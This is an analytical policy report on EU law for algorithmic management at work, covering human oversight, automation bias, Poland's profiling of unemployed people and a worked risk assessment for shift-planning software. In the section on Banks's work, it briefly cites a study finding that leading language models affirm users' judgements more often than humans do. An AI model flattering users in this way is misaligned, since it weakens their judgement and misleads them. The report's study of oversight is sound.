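Widespread use alone does not show that a law is necessary, since a widely used system may be harmless. Aloisi and De Stefano cite a Eurofound study that associates algorithmic performance monitoring with more job strain, exhaustion and conflict between work and family. This association could also arise because employers monitor jobs that were already stressful. Research for the Commission by Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani (2026) found that negative outcomes tend to grow when several such practices affect the same worker. It also found large differences between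 countries, which suggests that institutions and how employers organise work matter, not just the software.

### Whether there is a gap in the law

The employers are right that existing law already applies to Ana's warehouse. If the leave software caused serious stress, the employer would have to deal with it under the 1989 directive, even without the AI Act. But the counter-opinion overstates the protection. It describes Article 22 of the GDPR as a ban on fully automated decisions in employment, but leaves out the exceptions. It also lists the Platform Work Directive among the laws that protect workers, while opposing the extension of similar rules to ordinary companies.

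Aloisi and De Stefano point out that an employer can comply fully with data protection law and still set unreasonable targets or unfair schedules, because that law was never meant to regulate working conditions. The University of Oxford's *Regulating AI at Work* (2026) similarly finds that the rules that apply in the workplace leave the harms of algorithmic management largely unaddressed. A Commission study from March 2025 found that EU law reduces some of the risks but that others persist, according to a summary by LexisNexis.

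The employers' argument for enforcing existing law first has also become weaker. The Digital Omnibus has since postponed the AI Act's duties on personnel software and weakened the duty on AI literacy, which the counter-opinion had cited as a protection. The employers could reply that the postponement is a reason to wait, because nobody yet knows how well the Act will work. Waiting is reasonable for rules that might duplicate the Act, such as those on training overseers, but harder to justify for protection against retaliation, which neither Article 22 nor the Act's rules on oversight provide.

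### Whether guidance works without sanctions

The two sides also disagree about why employers fail to involve workers. If employers don't know how, guidance and training should help. But if they avoid it because consultation takes time and may produce objections, guidance will mostly reach employers who were already willing.

Survey results cited by the European Parliament suggest that information often fails to reach workers. Fewer than half of employees said their employer had told them about its use of digital technologies, and only 18% had received a detailed explanation that included their rights. More than half of employers and managers, however, said they had informed their staff. Some managers may believe that a short notice was enough. Clear guidance on what to explain, or a law that specified it, could help them.

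These results do not prove that a new law would work better. Employers already have some duties to inform and consult, so part of the problem may be poor enforcement, as the employers argue. New laws can also be poorly applied, as with the Platform Work Directive, which only four member states implemented on time. The TransFormWork 2 findings cannot settle the question either, because they do not compare similar workplaces with and without binding rules. Bulgaria could provide a better test because its right to a review covers only remote workers, so researchers could compare how employers treat them and their colleagues on site.

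A worker can rely on a law in court even if most employers never read it, an advantage that does not depend on this evidence. Guidance is better suited to questions such as how to explain a forecast to a driver, where a good answer depends on the software and the person. The Commission could make the explanation compulsory and leave such details to the social partners.

### Who should decide on deployment

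The hardest disagreement to resolve with evidence is about who decides whether and how to use an AI system. Employers regard this decision as part of running a business. They pay for the software, answer for the results and may need to act quickly. They accept dialogue with workers but do not want to have to get their permission.

ETUC wants workers to have a say in how employers use AI, beyond the chance to be heard. It would allow monitoring software only where the employer has a justified interest and has negotiated an agreement with trade unions or workers' representatives. The representatives could also regularly review AI systems, demand changes and consult outside experts at the employer's expense. Aloisi and De Stefano similarly argue that workers have no real influence if they hear about a system only shortly before it is installed, and want collective bargaining to cover its design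 and introduction.

They cite an OECD experiment in three German firms, in which consultation with workers preserved the productivity gains from new technology and improved job quality. This is evidence against the fear that involving workers must make companies less productive. But the sample is small, and the experiment tested only consultation, so it can't show what would happen if workers could block a system.

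Parliament chose to require consultation. Before letting the warehouse's leave software refuse requests by itself rather than advise managers, management would have to discuss workload, health effects, bias and human oversight with the workers' representatives. Management could normally go ahead despite their objections, as under the 2020 agreement. Under ETUC's proposals, the software could probably only advise.

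## Whether human checkers catch a system's errors

A right to human review, or a manager with the final say, helps workers only if the person who checks the system notices its mistakes. How much review helps Ana depends on the catch rate, which is the share of the software's wrong refusals that her manager notices and reverses. The evidence on catch rates is mostly indirect. It comes from offices where staff could overrule a system, and from experiments in which researchers knew how the system was biased.

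### Poland's profiling of unemployed people

The software that Poland's job centres used from 2014 to sort unemployed people drew on 24 pieces of data, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. Registration supplied eight, including age, gender, disability and length of unemployment, and clerks collected the rest in an interview. The questions sounded open, but the clerk had to pick the closest answer from a list, such as one of 22 obstacles to returning to work. Each entry received a score from 0 to 8, according to GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019), and the total put the person in one of three profiles. The shares in the table come from HIIG, a research institute in Berlin.

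| Profile | Who was in it | Share | Help available |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Qualified people likely to find work fairly quickly | 2% | Limited, though sometimes training vouchers or money to start a business |
| II | People who lacked skills or education but had prospects | 65% | The widest range of programmes |
| III | People with serious difficulties, such as chronic illness or addiction | 33% | Very little in practice |

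The ministry meant the profile as advice, and clerks could refuse it. But the ministry also wanted job centres to decide more uniformly, and every refusal worked against that. The clerk's judgement mattered more because unemployed people could not appeal against the result, as Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska point out in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (2018).

Early statistics indicated that clerks overrode the software in just under 1 in 100 cases. If one profile in ten was wrong, overrides could have corrected at most a tenth of the errors. The share of errors that clerks caught is unknown, because nobody knows how many profiles were wrong.

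Clerks rarely overrode the software. AlgorithmWatch reports that they mostly lacked the time to consider each case in detail, and that they feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. Trust in the software does not explain the lack of overrides. In a government evaluation, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. (GISWatch gives the 44% as a share of staff.)

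Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, studied this reluctance through interviews, documents and statistics. They attribute it partly to the policy, which was ambiguous and came with electronic surveillance of staff, and partly to local managers and working conditions. They also found that clerks worked around the software without openly correcting it. A clerk could presumably do this by choosing a different answer from the list to get the profile she wanted. The official override rate therefore understates the clerks' influence, and the ministry could not learn from these hidden corrections because they looked like ordinary results.

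*How Context Matters*, a later study of the same software, groups the influences on clerks' oversight into four types: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. Earlier research had focused on mental limitations that lead people to rely too much on automated systems. A training course on those limitations would not have changed the Polish clerks' workload or supervisors.

The scheme ended because of pressure from outside the job centres. The Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights organisation, obtained the interview questions and scoring rules through freedom of information requests and published them. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found that the system was ineffective and could lead to discrimination. The scoring rules treated women differently from men, and single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to end up in profile III. The Human Rights Commissioner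 took the case to the Constitutional Court, which ruled in 2018 that parliament should have specified the data in a law instead of leaving this to the government. The ruling did not settle whether the clerks' oversight had been adequate. The government then decided to scrap the system by December 2019.

### Professionals who knew the system was biased

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment in which 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany acted as checkers, with no supervisor to fear. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues published it in 2024 as *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

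The researchers had first asked 528 members of the public to add up numbers for five minutes, and to decide how much of the return on a loan to pay back to the lender. Each professional then saw 12 pairs of these people and chose whom to hire or lend to. The professionals knew each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

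The professionals worked under one of three conditions:

- 460 decided without AI.
- 474 received advice from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality.
- 477 received advice from a "generic" system that used both, and that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

The researchers told the people using the generic system that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade, so a recruiter could see that an applicant had lost points for being a woman.

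The professionals followed the generic system as often as the fair one, but followed neither very closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, which is close to chance. The generic system still changed the outcome. Professionals who decided without AI somewhat favoured women, while those who used the generic system discriminated against them.

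Gaudeul and colleagues interpret this as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Algorithm aversion is a tendency to distrust an algorithm's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. People who distrusted the advice still adopted its bias because they did not specifically reject the discriminatory part. The 477 people with the generic system made 5,724 choices in total, and over that many choices a small influence in the same direction adds up.

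The number of overrides can therefore be a poor guide to the quality of oversight. Suppose the warehouse's leave software refuses 1,000 requests, 50 of them wrongly. A manager who reverses one in five refusals at random will correct about 10 of the wrong ones and overturn about 190 correct ones. Another manager reverses only 50 refusals, but 40 of those were wrong, so she catches four times as many errors with a quarter of the overrides.

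The experiment can't show how much the warning helped, because everyone who used the generic system received it. An unwarned group might have discriminated more. It also can't show what effect the explanations had, because both groups with AI saw them.

Pay may also have influenced the participants' decisions. Most would have earned significantly more by following either system than they did by choosing for themselves, so a recruiter who overrode the generic system to be fairer risked losing pay. Real managers face similar pressures. In interviews and workshops with 13 of the participants, the researchers found that professionals put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. Ana's manager, whose bonus depends on a fully staffed August, might do the same.

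### When no single decision looks wrong

HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment that tested a bias that is harder to see. Participants chose three of five job candidates to interview. Four of the five were equally qualified, and their names and affiliations, such as treasurer of an Asian student union, signalled their race. Participants had no AI advice in the first of four rounds. In the other three, they received recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased.

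The researchers simulated the recommendations to control the amount of bias, which they based on their earlier study of three common AI systems. Participants' choices tended to mirror the bias in the recommendations.

Any three of the four qualified candidates would have been a defensible choice, so participants could detect the bias only by comparing rounds. Polish clerks had a similar problem. A clerk interviewing a single mother could see that profile III did not suit her, but could not tell from one interview that the scoring rules put single mothers in that profile more often.

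Neither experiment tested people checking the latest AI systems. The Joint Research Centre used a conventional statistical model, and the Washington team only imitated AI. A current language model can write a fluent justification for each recommendation, which may make its errors more persuasive. But the justification could also give the checker something specific to verify, so the effect is hard to predict without a test.

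### Knowing about automation bias and finding an error

These results help to distinguish knowing about automation bias from knowing which recommendations are wrong. Ana's manager may know that people rely too much on software and still not know which of today's 300 recommendations is wrong. To find out, she needs independent information, such as the rota.

A general warning can make her override the software more often, but unless she can also recognise errors, she may end up like the manager who reverses every fifth refusal. Warnings about specific weaknesses are more useful. If she learns that the order forecast is unreliable in August, for example, she knows which requests to look at and what to check.

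Some errors are visible only across many decisions. If the software refused 30% of part-time workers' requests and 15% of full-time workers', a manager who saw one request at a time might never notice. Someone else should compare the refusal rates and investigate the reasons. The difference alone would not prove unfairness, because part-time workers' requests might be for busier weeks.

Even a checker who has found an error needs a reason and an opportunity to act on it. Many Polish job centres thought poorly of the software, yet their clerks rarely overrode it. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment could see how gender affected the grades, but they had little to gain from correcting for it. People who know about automation bias are more likely to see why they need time, independent information and tests, but this awareness is a poor substitute for any of them.

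### What is known about the remedies

There are many proposals for improving oversight but few measured effects. The Polish case and the two experiments support only modest conclusions:

| Remedy | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Remove gender and nationality from the system | Reduced gender bias in decisions, but not nationality bias |
| Warn people that the system may discriminate | Warned professionals followed it as often as a fair system; no unwarned group for comparison |
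| Show how each characteristic affects the grade | Did not prevent discrimination; no group without explanations |
| Give checkers more time | Lack of time deterred Polish clerks; no test of extra time |
| Tell checkers how their decisions turned out | Professionals asked for this; no test of its effect |

Changing the system before anyone had to check it had the clearest effect, but it also lowered accuracy. In the hiring task, the fair model was 84.5% accurate, compared with 91.3% for the generic one. Choosing between them means deciding how much accuracy to give up for equal treatment, and a recruiter should not have to make that decision during a working day.

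An intervention that reduces bias may still leave most of it in place. One intervention in the Washington experiment lowered bias by 13%. The effect of training also fades over time.

Another proposal is to have people judge a case before they see the system's output. Ana's manager would read the request, check the rota and write down "grant" or "refuse", and only then see the recommendation. If the two differed, she would look again. This gives her an independent view, but it uses up much of the time the software was supposed to save. At three minutes each, 300 requests would take 15 hours. Doing this for a random 30 would take an hour and a half and show how often she and the software disagree, but it would not protect the other 270 workers.

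Feedback is difficult because the manager rarely learns that a refusal she approved was wrong. Ana may just cancel her trip. Planted test errors, like the fictional threats in X-ray screening, avoid this problem because whoever plants the error knows the right answer. The warehouse can then calculate a catch rate and tell each manager what she missed. It could also test a remedy by having half its managers judge requests first while the other half work as usual, then comparing how many of the same 20 planted errors each group caught. However, a good score shows only that managers can find the kinds of errors that someone thought to plant.

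### Whether oversight rules make faulty systems look safe

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, the policy scholar Ben Green (2021) examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms used by governments. He reviewed evidence on training, on explanations and on having people judge a case before seeing the algorithm's output, and concluded that people are unable to do what these policies expect of them. The policies may therefore do harm, because they give legitimacy to faulty or controversial systems. Officials can adopt a questionable algorithm because a person will check it. If the algorithm causes harm, the officials and the company that sold it can blame that person.

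The Polish case fits this argument well. As long as clerks had the final say, the ministry could describe the profile as advice. Without them, the ministry would have found it harder to avoid defending the scoring rules, including their different treatment of women.

Green proposes "institutional oversight" in two stages. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review this justification democratically, and the agency could not adopt the algorithm without approval. Under this proposal, the Polish ministry would have had to test whether clerks with a normal workload could recognise and correct unsuitable profiles. A pilot in a few job centres might have shown that clerks lacked the time to do this before the software was used nationwide.

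One objection is that Green infers too much from badly arranged oversight. Polish clerks had too little time and too little support from their superiors, and the Joint Research Centre's professionals had a financial reason to accept biased advice. Neither case shows what well-informed people could achieve with enough time, real authority and a reason to care about errors. Green's evidence also stops at 2022. But his proposal does not depend on oversight always failing, because it requires the agency to show that oversight works in its own case. That is reasonable if the agency wants to rely on oversight as a safeguard.

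Democratic approval does not ensure that lawmakers have seen how a system works. Poland's parliament passed the law that introduced profiling, but Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska note that it contained only basic information about the three profiles. The method for sorting people into them existed only in the software. A public review can catch such problems only if the reviewers see the scoring rules and the test results. Green's proposal also covers only governments. At Ana's warehouse, the closest equivalent would be a review by the workers' representatives, whom management can normally overrule.

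Other researchers want to improve oversight after a system is in use. Levitina calls for continuous and rigorous assessment of whether human control is effective. This would add to Green's test before adoption, because oversight that works in a pilot can deteriorate when the workload doubles. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of its experiment, recommends a shift from individual checkers to an integrated system. Developers would design and update AI with fairness in mind, organisations would train staff and give clear guidance on when to override it, and someone would monitor the results. Checkers would also receive data on their own performance and possible biases. The measures are sensible, but the experiment did not test them in combination.

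### The people around the checker

Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that the quality of oversight depends on relationships between people more than on how one person interacts with a system. She draws on research suggesting that professionals develop much of their expertise by working with others. If so, an employer cannot secure good oversight just by assigning a competent person to monitor the system.

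She discusses three kinds of relationship, all of which exist at the warehouse. The first is between the people who use the software. Ana's manager might once have asked a colleague about a difficult request and learned that a driver wanted to swap weeks. A confident recommendation from the software gives her less reason to ask. The second is between users and developers. The provider may not know that its forecast fails every August unless managers report it. The third is between the manager and Ana. If they talk, the manager may learn why that week matters.

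Banks also worries that AI systems may make people less willing to accept criticism. She cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgements 49% more often than humans did, and users preferred the models that did so. A manager who gets used to a system that agrees with her may find it harder to accept a colleague's criticism.

This approach explains the Polish case better than a focus on individual attention does, although the relationship that mattered most there was probably between clerks and their superiors. It is harder to turn into a test, because the quality of a manager's relationships with her colleagues is less easy to measure than the number of planted errors she catches. Colleagues can also reinforce each other's mistakes. Assessors could test managers alone and in pairs to see whether talking to each other helps them find more errors.

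### Who answers for automation bias

The AI Act requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first provision in EU law to name a cognitive bias. They argue that the duty fits poorly with what psychologists know about the bias's causes. Providers control the software's design and instructions, but the employer controls the workload, training and working environment, which can also lead people to rely too much on a system.

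Suppose the provider of the leave software clearly warns about automation bias, but the warehouse gives its manager 48 seconds per request, and she approves 60 wrong refusals. The provider can cite its warning, and the warehouse can cite the manager's training and authority to override. The article on human oversight gives only the provider a duty concerning automation bias, even though the warehouse set the manager's workload.

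Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as just notifying people that the bias exists. Because the Act requires oversight to be effective, they think providers should have to take measures that reduce over-reliance. They also consider it plausible that employers share the duty to enable awareness, to the extent that employers control the causes of the bias. They would read the provision on automation bias together with the employer's duty to assign competent overseers. That reading would make the warehouse answerable for at least part of the problem, but the Act does not state it explicitly.

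Proving a violation would be difficult even if the responsibilities were clear. Awareness is a state of mind, and one wrong approval does not show that a manager relied too much on the software, because she may have weighed the evidence carefully and still made a mistake. Researchers normally need many decisions, and often an experiment, to establish a bias. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who could examine the training material or the times at which a manager approved each decision. If she approved 40 refusals in two minutes, the log would be strong evidence that she had not read them.

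It can also be unclear what the right decision would have been. In one example, the provider of a recruitment system considers it fair if every group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The employer invites three of ten women and four of ten men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the result fails the provider's test. But the employer may still consider the selection fair, and EU discrimination law relies more on context than on a fixed percentage. If people disagree about whether the output was wrong, it is hard to prove that the recruiter should have rejected it.

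The focus on automation bias could also encourage the opposite mistake, which is rejecting too many of the software's recommendations. A provider worried about liability might design its software in a way that leads people to do this. The extra errors would harm the employer, and some workers or applicants would lose out when people rejected correct recommendations. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the legislators may have accepted this risk in order to protect human autonomy. Ana is better off with a manager who wrongly grants leave than with one who wrongly refuses it, but wrongly granted leave may be unwelcome to the drivers who have to cover her shifts.

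Under one proposal, the technical standards for the AI Act would refer to current research on automation bias, so that providers, and ideally employers, have to keep up with it. A standard could include a checklist of causes and remedies that psychologists have verified. Testing each oversight arrangement directly may be the best approach, but legislators and standards bodies seem unlikely to require something so expensive for every high-risk system. An employer could start with the systems whose errors do the most harm.

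## A worked risk assessment for giving a system more authority

Suppose the company that owns Ana's warehouse uses software to plan shifts for 500 workers at two sites. Each person works about 20 shifts a month, so the software makes roughly 10,000 decisions a month about who works when. At present it only advises, and a manager approves every shift before it goes on the rota. Management now wants the software to publish the rota by itself unless a manager vetoes a shift within 24 hours. Later it wants to drop the veto too. Both changes would raise the application level, and a risk assessment should end in a yes or a no to each. It can get there in eight steps:

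1. Define the change.
2. List who could be harmed.
3. Estimate how often the software fails.
4. Estimate how many failures become harm at the new level.
5. Set a ceiling on harm before seeing any test results.
6. Test the software and the people who check it.
7. Compare the results with the ceiling and decide.
8. Fix the conditions for going back.

The ceiling on errors has to be set before the test, because a manager who already knows the software gets 1.3% of shifts wrong will easily find reasons to accept that rate.

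### The employer's duty to assess

EU employers had to assess risks at work long before they used AI. *Council Directive 89/391/EEC* (1989) makes them responsible for workers' safety and health "in every aspect related to the work". They must avoid risks where they can, evaluate the rest and combat them at source. They must also have a risk assessment that covers groups exposed to particular risks, which could include night workers.

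Shift planning can affect health, for example when a driver gets too little sleep between two shifts. The company must also adjust its protective measures when circumstances change. An assessment made when managers approved every shift is therefore unlikely to be enough once the software publishes the rota by itself. Before that happens, the company has to consult workers or their representatives about what the new technology means for health and safety, and train the workers it affects.

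The directive doesn't prescribe a method or a level of acceptable risk. It also covers only safety and health, so a rota that gives all the well-paid Sunday shifts to men might be unlawful and still not appear in the assessment. Unlike the 2020 agreement, the directive creates duties that member states must write into national law and supervise. Workers who consider the employer's measures inadequate can appeal to the responsible authority.

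### Matching oversight to risk

*AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) offers a quick way to choose a level of oversight. The assessor rates the system's influence on the decision, compared with other evidence, as low, medium or high. The assessor then rates the consequence of a wrong decision on the same scale, considering how severe and likely the harm is and whether anyone would notice the error in time. A matrix turns the two ratings into a level of risk and a form of oversight. For the highest risk, the paper prescribes a "human in command", meaning that a person decides and the system only supports the decision.

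| Use | Influence | Consequence | Risk | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank loan approvals | High | High | High | Human in command |
| Predicting which students will struggle | High | Medium | Medium-high | Human in the loop |
| Scheduling patients' appointments | Medium | Low | Low to medium | Human on the loop |

Shift planning probably has high influence and medium consequences, so the matrix would keep a human in the loop. Management would have this answer within an hour, which is useful as a first check. But the software's influence grows when managers stop reading its proposals, so the rating depends partly on the oversight it is supposed to determine. The method also assumes that the oversight works. Kandikatla and Radeljić suggest human confirmation for collision avoidance in automated vehicles, where nobody would have time to give it.

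Other methods start from how much freedom a system has. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. It treats autonomy as a deliberate design decision, separate from the system's capabilities. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), for organisations that build their own AI agents, adopts these levels and requires stricter governance at the higher ones.

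*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) describes a system that analyses reports and answers questions about well equipment. The system was technically able to carry out tasks, but the organisation only let it advise. Nobody could check its outputs against independent facts, and engineers cannot correct a wrong equipment size once the equipment is down the well. The system could later get more autonomy on individual tasks if they are reversible and someone develops a reliable way to check them. Whether people can check a system's outputs and undo its actions seems a better guide to how much authority to give it than how capable it is. Shift plans are fairly easy to check and undo, at least until the shift starts.

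### Defining the change and who it could harm

"More autonomy" is too vague to assess. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) rates automation on three scales: who decides, how hard it is for people to override the system, and how slowly they detect a failure. The system's level is the highest of the three ratings, because one weak point can be enough to let errors through. If managers approved every shift but learned about mistakes only from complaints a month later, the software would count as highly automated.

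Besides the veto itself, the company's description of the change should therefore specify which shifts and sites the software plans, how many people it affects, who can veto at weekends, and how quickly someone would notice a bad rota.

The people at risk include the worker on a badly planned shift, the colleague who works next to an exhausted forklift driver, and the child whose father suddenly has to work on Saturday. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), looks at the risk to society as well as to the people at greatest risk. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* adds that if a measure shifts risk onto other people, the assessor should subtract the shifted risk from the measure's benefits.

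Averages can hide who bears the risk. If 80 harmful errors a month fall evenly on 500 workers, each worker experiences one about every six months. If half of the errors instead fall on 25 night workers, each night worker experiences an average of 1.6 a month.

Managers will not think of every harm themselves. *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021), a proposal for the Council of Europe, recommends that project teams work with the people affected to identify harms, judge their severity and plan remedies, and that they repeat this as the system or its surroundings change. For instance, a driver might point out that the last bus leaves before the late shift ends, a fact missing from the planning software's data.

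### How errors become harm

Srivastava and Sah split the expected loss from each decision into three factors:

**E[Loss] = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]**

P(F) is the probability that the system fails, P(H | F, A) is the probability that a failure causes harm at automation level A, and E[S | H] is the average severity of harm when it occurs. The formula follows from basic probability if only failures cause harm and the failure rate does not depend on the automation level. If every error that takes effect causes harm, P(H | F, A) is the share of errors that nobody stops, which the company can estimate from tests with planted errors.

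Suppose the software gets 2% of its 10,000 monthly decisions wrong, which makes 200 errors a month. It might, for example, assign someone to a vehicle she isn't trained to drive. Managers catch 60% of the errors when they have to approve each shift, but only 20% when they can only veto shifts, because any shift they don't look at goes ahead. When the software acts alone, they catch none. These numbers are invented, and measured catch rates could be higher or lower.

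| Application level | Errors caught | Harmful errors per month | Error rate that keeps harm at 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software advises | 60% | 80 | 2% |
| Managers can veto | 20% | 160 | 1% |
| Software acts alone | 0% | 200 | 0.8% |

At the advisory level, for example, 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.4 gives 80 harmful errors. In this example, moving from approval to a veto adds 80 harmful errors, while dropping the veto adds only 40, even though it sounds like the bigger step. So most of the protection is lost while a person is still formally in control.

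The company could get the veto level back down to 80 by halving the error rate or by raising the catch rate to 60%. Srivastava and Sah believe that organisations generally invest too much in accuracy and too little in stopping errors from taking effect, though they present no data on this. They recommend dividing the budget so that the last euro spent on each reduces the expected loss by the same amount.

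They illustrate the formula with an invented bank that handles 1,000 loan applications a month. The system fails in 3% of cases, and each harmful failure costs $50,000. With almost full automation, 85% of failures take effect, and the expected loss is $1,275,000 a month. With human review, only 15% take effect and the loss falls to $225,000, so the review saves far more than the $100,000 it costs. But this assumes that reviewers catch 85% of failures. If they caught 20%, the loss would still be $1.2 million, and the review would cost more than it saved.

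The formula also treats severity as equal at every level, which Srivastava and Sah acknowledge may be wrong. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), which covers AI agents that run computer networks, includes the design rule that autonomy raises the severity of failures. Bad advice mostly wastes time, but an agent that acts can make unsafe changes that people are slow to reverse. Similarly, a manager may correct a bad shift before anyone has planned around it, while an error discovered on the morning of the shift leaves a parent without childcare. If the average error did 50% more harm when the software acted alone, its error rate would have to fall to about 0.53%, not 0.8%.

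As software improves, the people checking it can also become less effective. Htin describes in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* how people stop paying attention to a system that is usually right. If halving the error rate to 1% also halved the catch rate at the veto level, from 20% to 10%, there would be 90 harmful errors a month, and the company would miss its target.

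### Deciding what is safe enough

A ceiling of 80 means that the new arrangement must be no worse than the old one. Safety engineers call this rule GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good as". In *Closing the gaps*, Burton and McDermid (2023) consider the rule a possible basis for judging automated driving where there are data on the system it replaces.

The result depends on the choice of baseline. If managers made 150 harmful errors a month when they planned shifts by hand, the company could claim 150 as its ceiling. Workers would then lose the improvement they have now, so the current 80 is the fairer choice. The word "globally" is also a weakness, because gains for the day shift can hide losses for the night shift. The company can deal with this by setting a ceiling for each group. But if the current level of harm is already too high, the rule does nothing to reduce it.

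British safety law goes further and requires employers to reduce many risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* traces the definition to a 1949 court case about a coal mine operator. The employer weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to reduce it, and may leave out a safety measure only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk. For example, it would be grossly disproportionate to spend £1 million to prevent five workers from bruising their knees, but not to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people.

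Most cases lie in between, and HSE has no formula for them. One of its divisions starts from the rule of thumb that a measure to protect workers can cost up to three times its benefit before the cost becomes grossly disproportionate.

An ordinary comparison of costs and benefits gives employers more leeway than ALARP does. Under the Learned Hand formula in American negligence law, someone is careless if they omit a precaution whose cost (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) times the size of the loss (L). Suppose a second person to check the rota costs €6,000 a month and prevents 80 errors, each of which does €50 of harm on average. The benefit is €4,000, so the company could do without the second checker under the Hand formula. Under ALARP with a factor of three, it would have to pay up to €12,000, so it would have to hire one.

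The €50 figure is debatable. At €80 per error the benefit would be €6,400, and even the Hand formula would require the second checker. HSE therefore wants employers to vary their assumptions and see whether the answer changes, and it doesn't accept a cost-benefit analysis as the only argument. Htin adds that with AI, nobody can put a cost on checking an output that people can't verify, and the probability of harm is often unknown because organisations don't disclose their failures. He would make the formula usable by specifying the precautions, such as training staff on how the system fails, and by collecting incident reports.

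How far cost should count under the AI Act is disputed. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) criticised the draft's demand to reduce risks "as far as possible" and suggested ALARP as a compromise. The legislators instead required providers to reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible. Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, still interprets the final Act in terms of ALARP, which would let a provider stop once further measures became grossly disproportionate. This reading would be practical, but a court could reject it because "technically feasible" does not obviously refer to cost.

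Sometimes the right decision is to stop, whatever the benefits. Burton and McDermid think regulators should be able to prohibit a system if no suitable standard exists and nobody has justified another way to reach a tolerable risk, though they admit this may seem draconian. An employer could adopt a similar rule and refuse to raise a system's level of authority if nobody can halt it in time, or if nobody knows how many of its errors people catch. The rule will occasionally block a useful system only because it is hard to measure, but the employer can lift the block by measuring it.

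The company can combine these rules by applying the stop rule first, then taking the current level of harm as its ceiling, and finally using ALARP to look for affordable ways to reduce harm further. A plain cost-benefit test protects workers least, because it treats a euro saved by the company as equal to a euro's worth of harm to a driver. It also fits poorly with the 1989 directive, whose preamble says that safety should not be subordinated to purely economic considerations. Suppose the company sets a limit of 80 harmful errors a month, and separately requires that fewer than one decision in 10,000 breach the legal minimum rest between shifts.

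### What a test can prove

The simplest test is to check n independent decisions and find no errors. If the true error rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the highest error rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives this formula for medical trials in which no patient suffers a given side effect. For all but small samples, this limit is close to 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

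About 300 clean cases therefore support the claim that the error rate is below 1%, and about 30,000 support the claim that it is below 1 in 10,000. The shift-planning software makes 300 decisions in about a day but takes three months to make 30,000. The 95% describes how reliable the test is, because if the true rate were 1% or more, 300 clean cases in a row would come up at most about 5% of the time.

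A test that allows no errors will often fail good software. A system with an error rate of 0.5%, half the veto level, would still make at least one error in 300 cases about 78% of the time and so fail. Checking more cases and allowing a few errors is better. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) shows how to calculate the number of cases from the error rate the tester expects and the precision needed. If the company checks 2,000 random decisions, it can accept up to 12 errors and still conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. The system with the 0.5% error rate would then pass about four times out of five.

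The test cases also have to resemble real use. Suppose the software gets 1% of shifts wrong in normal weeks and 11% in peak weeks, and that 10% of all shifts fall in peak weeks. The overall error rate is 2%. If only 2% of the test cases come from peak weeks, the test will show an error rate of about 1.2%. As *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* explains, testers can correct this by re-weighting the results according to how often each kind of situation occurs in practice. This works only if the test includes enough peak weeks to estimate their error rate.

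A good overall result may be weak evidence about small groups. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, notes that the rule of three also applies to subgroups. If only 30 of 300 clean cases concern night workers, the test supports only the claim that the failure rate for them is below about 10%.

Someone must also be able to recognise an error. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of medical studies that report no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, in how many patients and for how long. Complaints alone are not enough to identify errors, so an independent checker should compare each test decision with training records and rest times, and ask some workers whether the shift was workable.

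### The decision and the way back

Suppose the company checks 2,000 decisions and finds 10 errors. The observed error rate is 0.5%, but the true rate could be as high as about 0.85% at 95% confidence, and a careful assessor uses the higher figure. At that rate, the veto level would produce up to 68 harmful errors a month if managers caught 20% of errors, and up to about 76 if they caught only 10%. Without a veto, the software could cause 85. The ceiling is 80, so the company can let the software act only if managers keep their veto.

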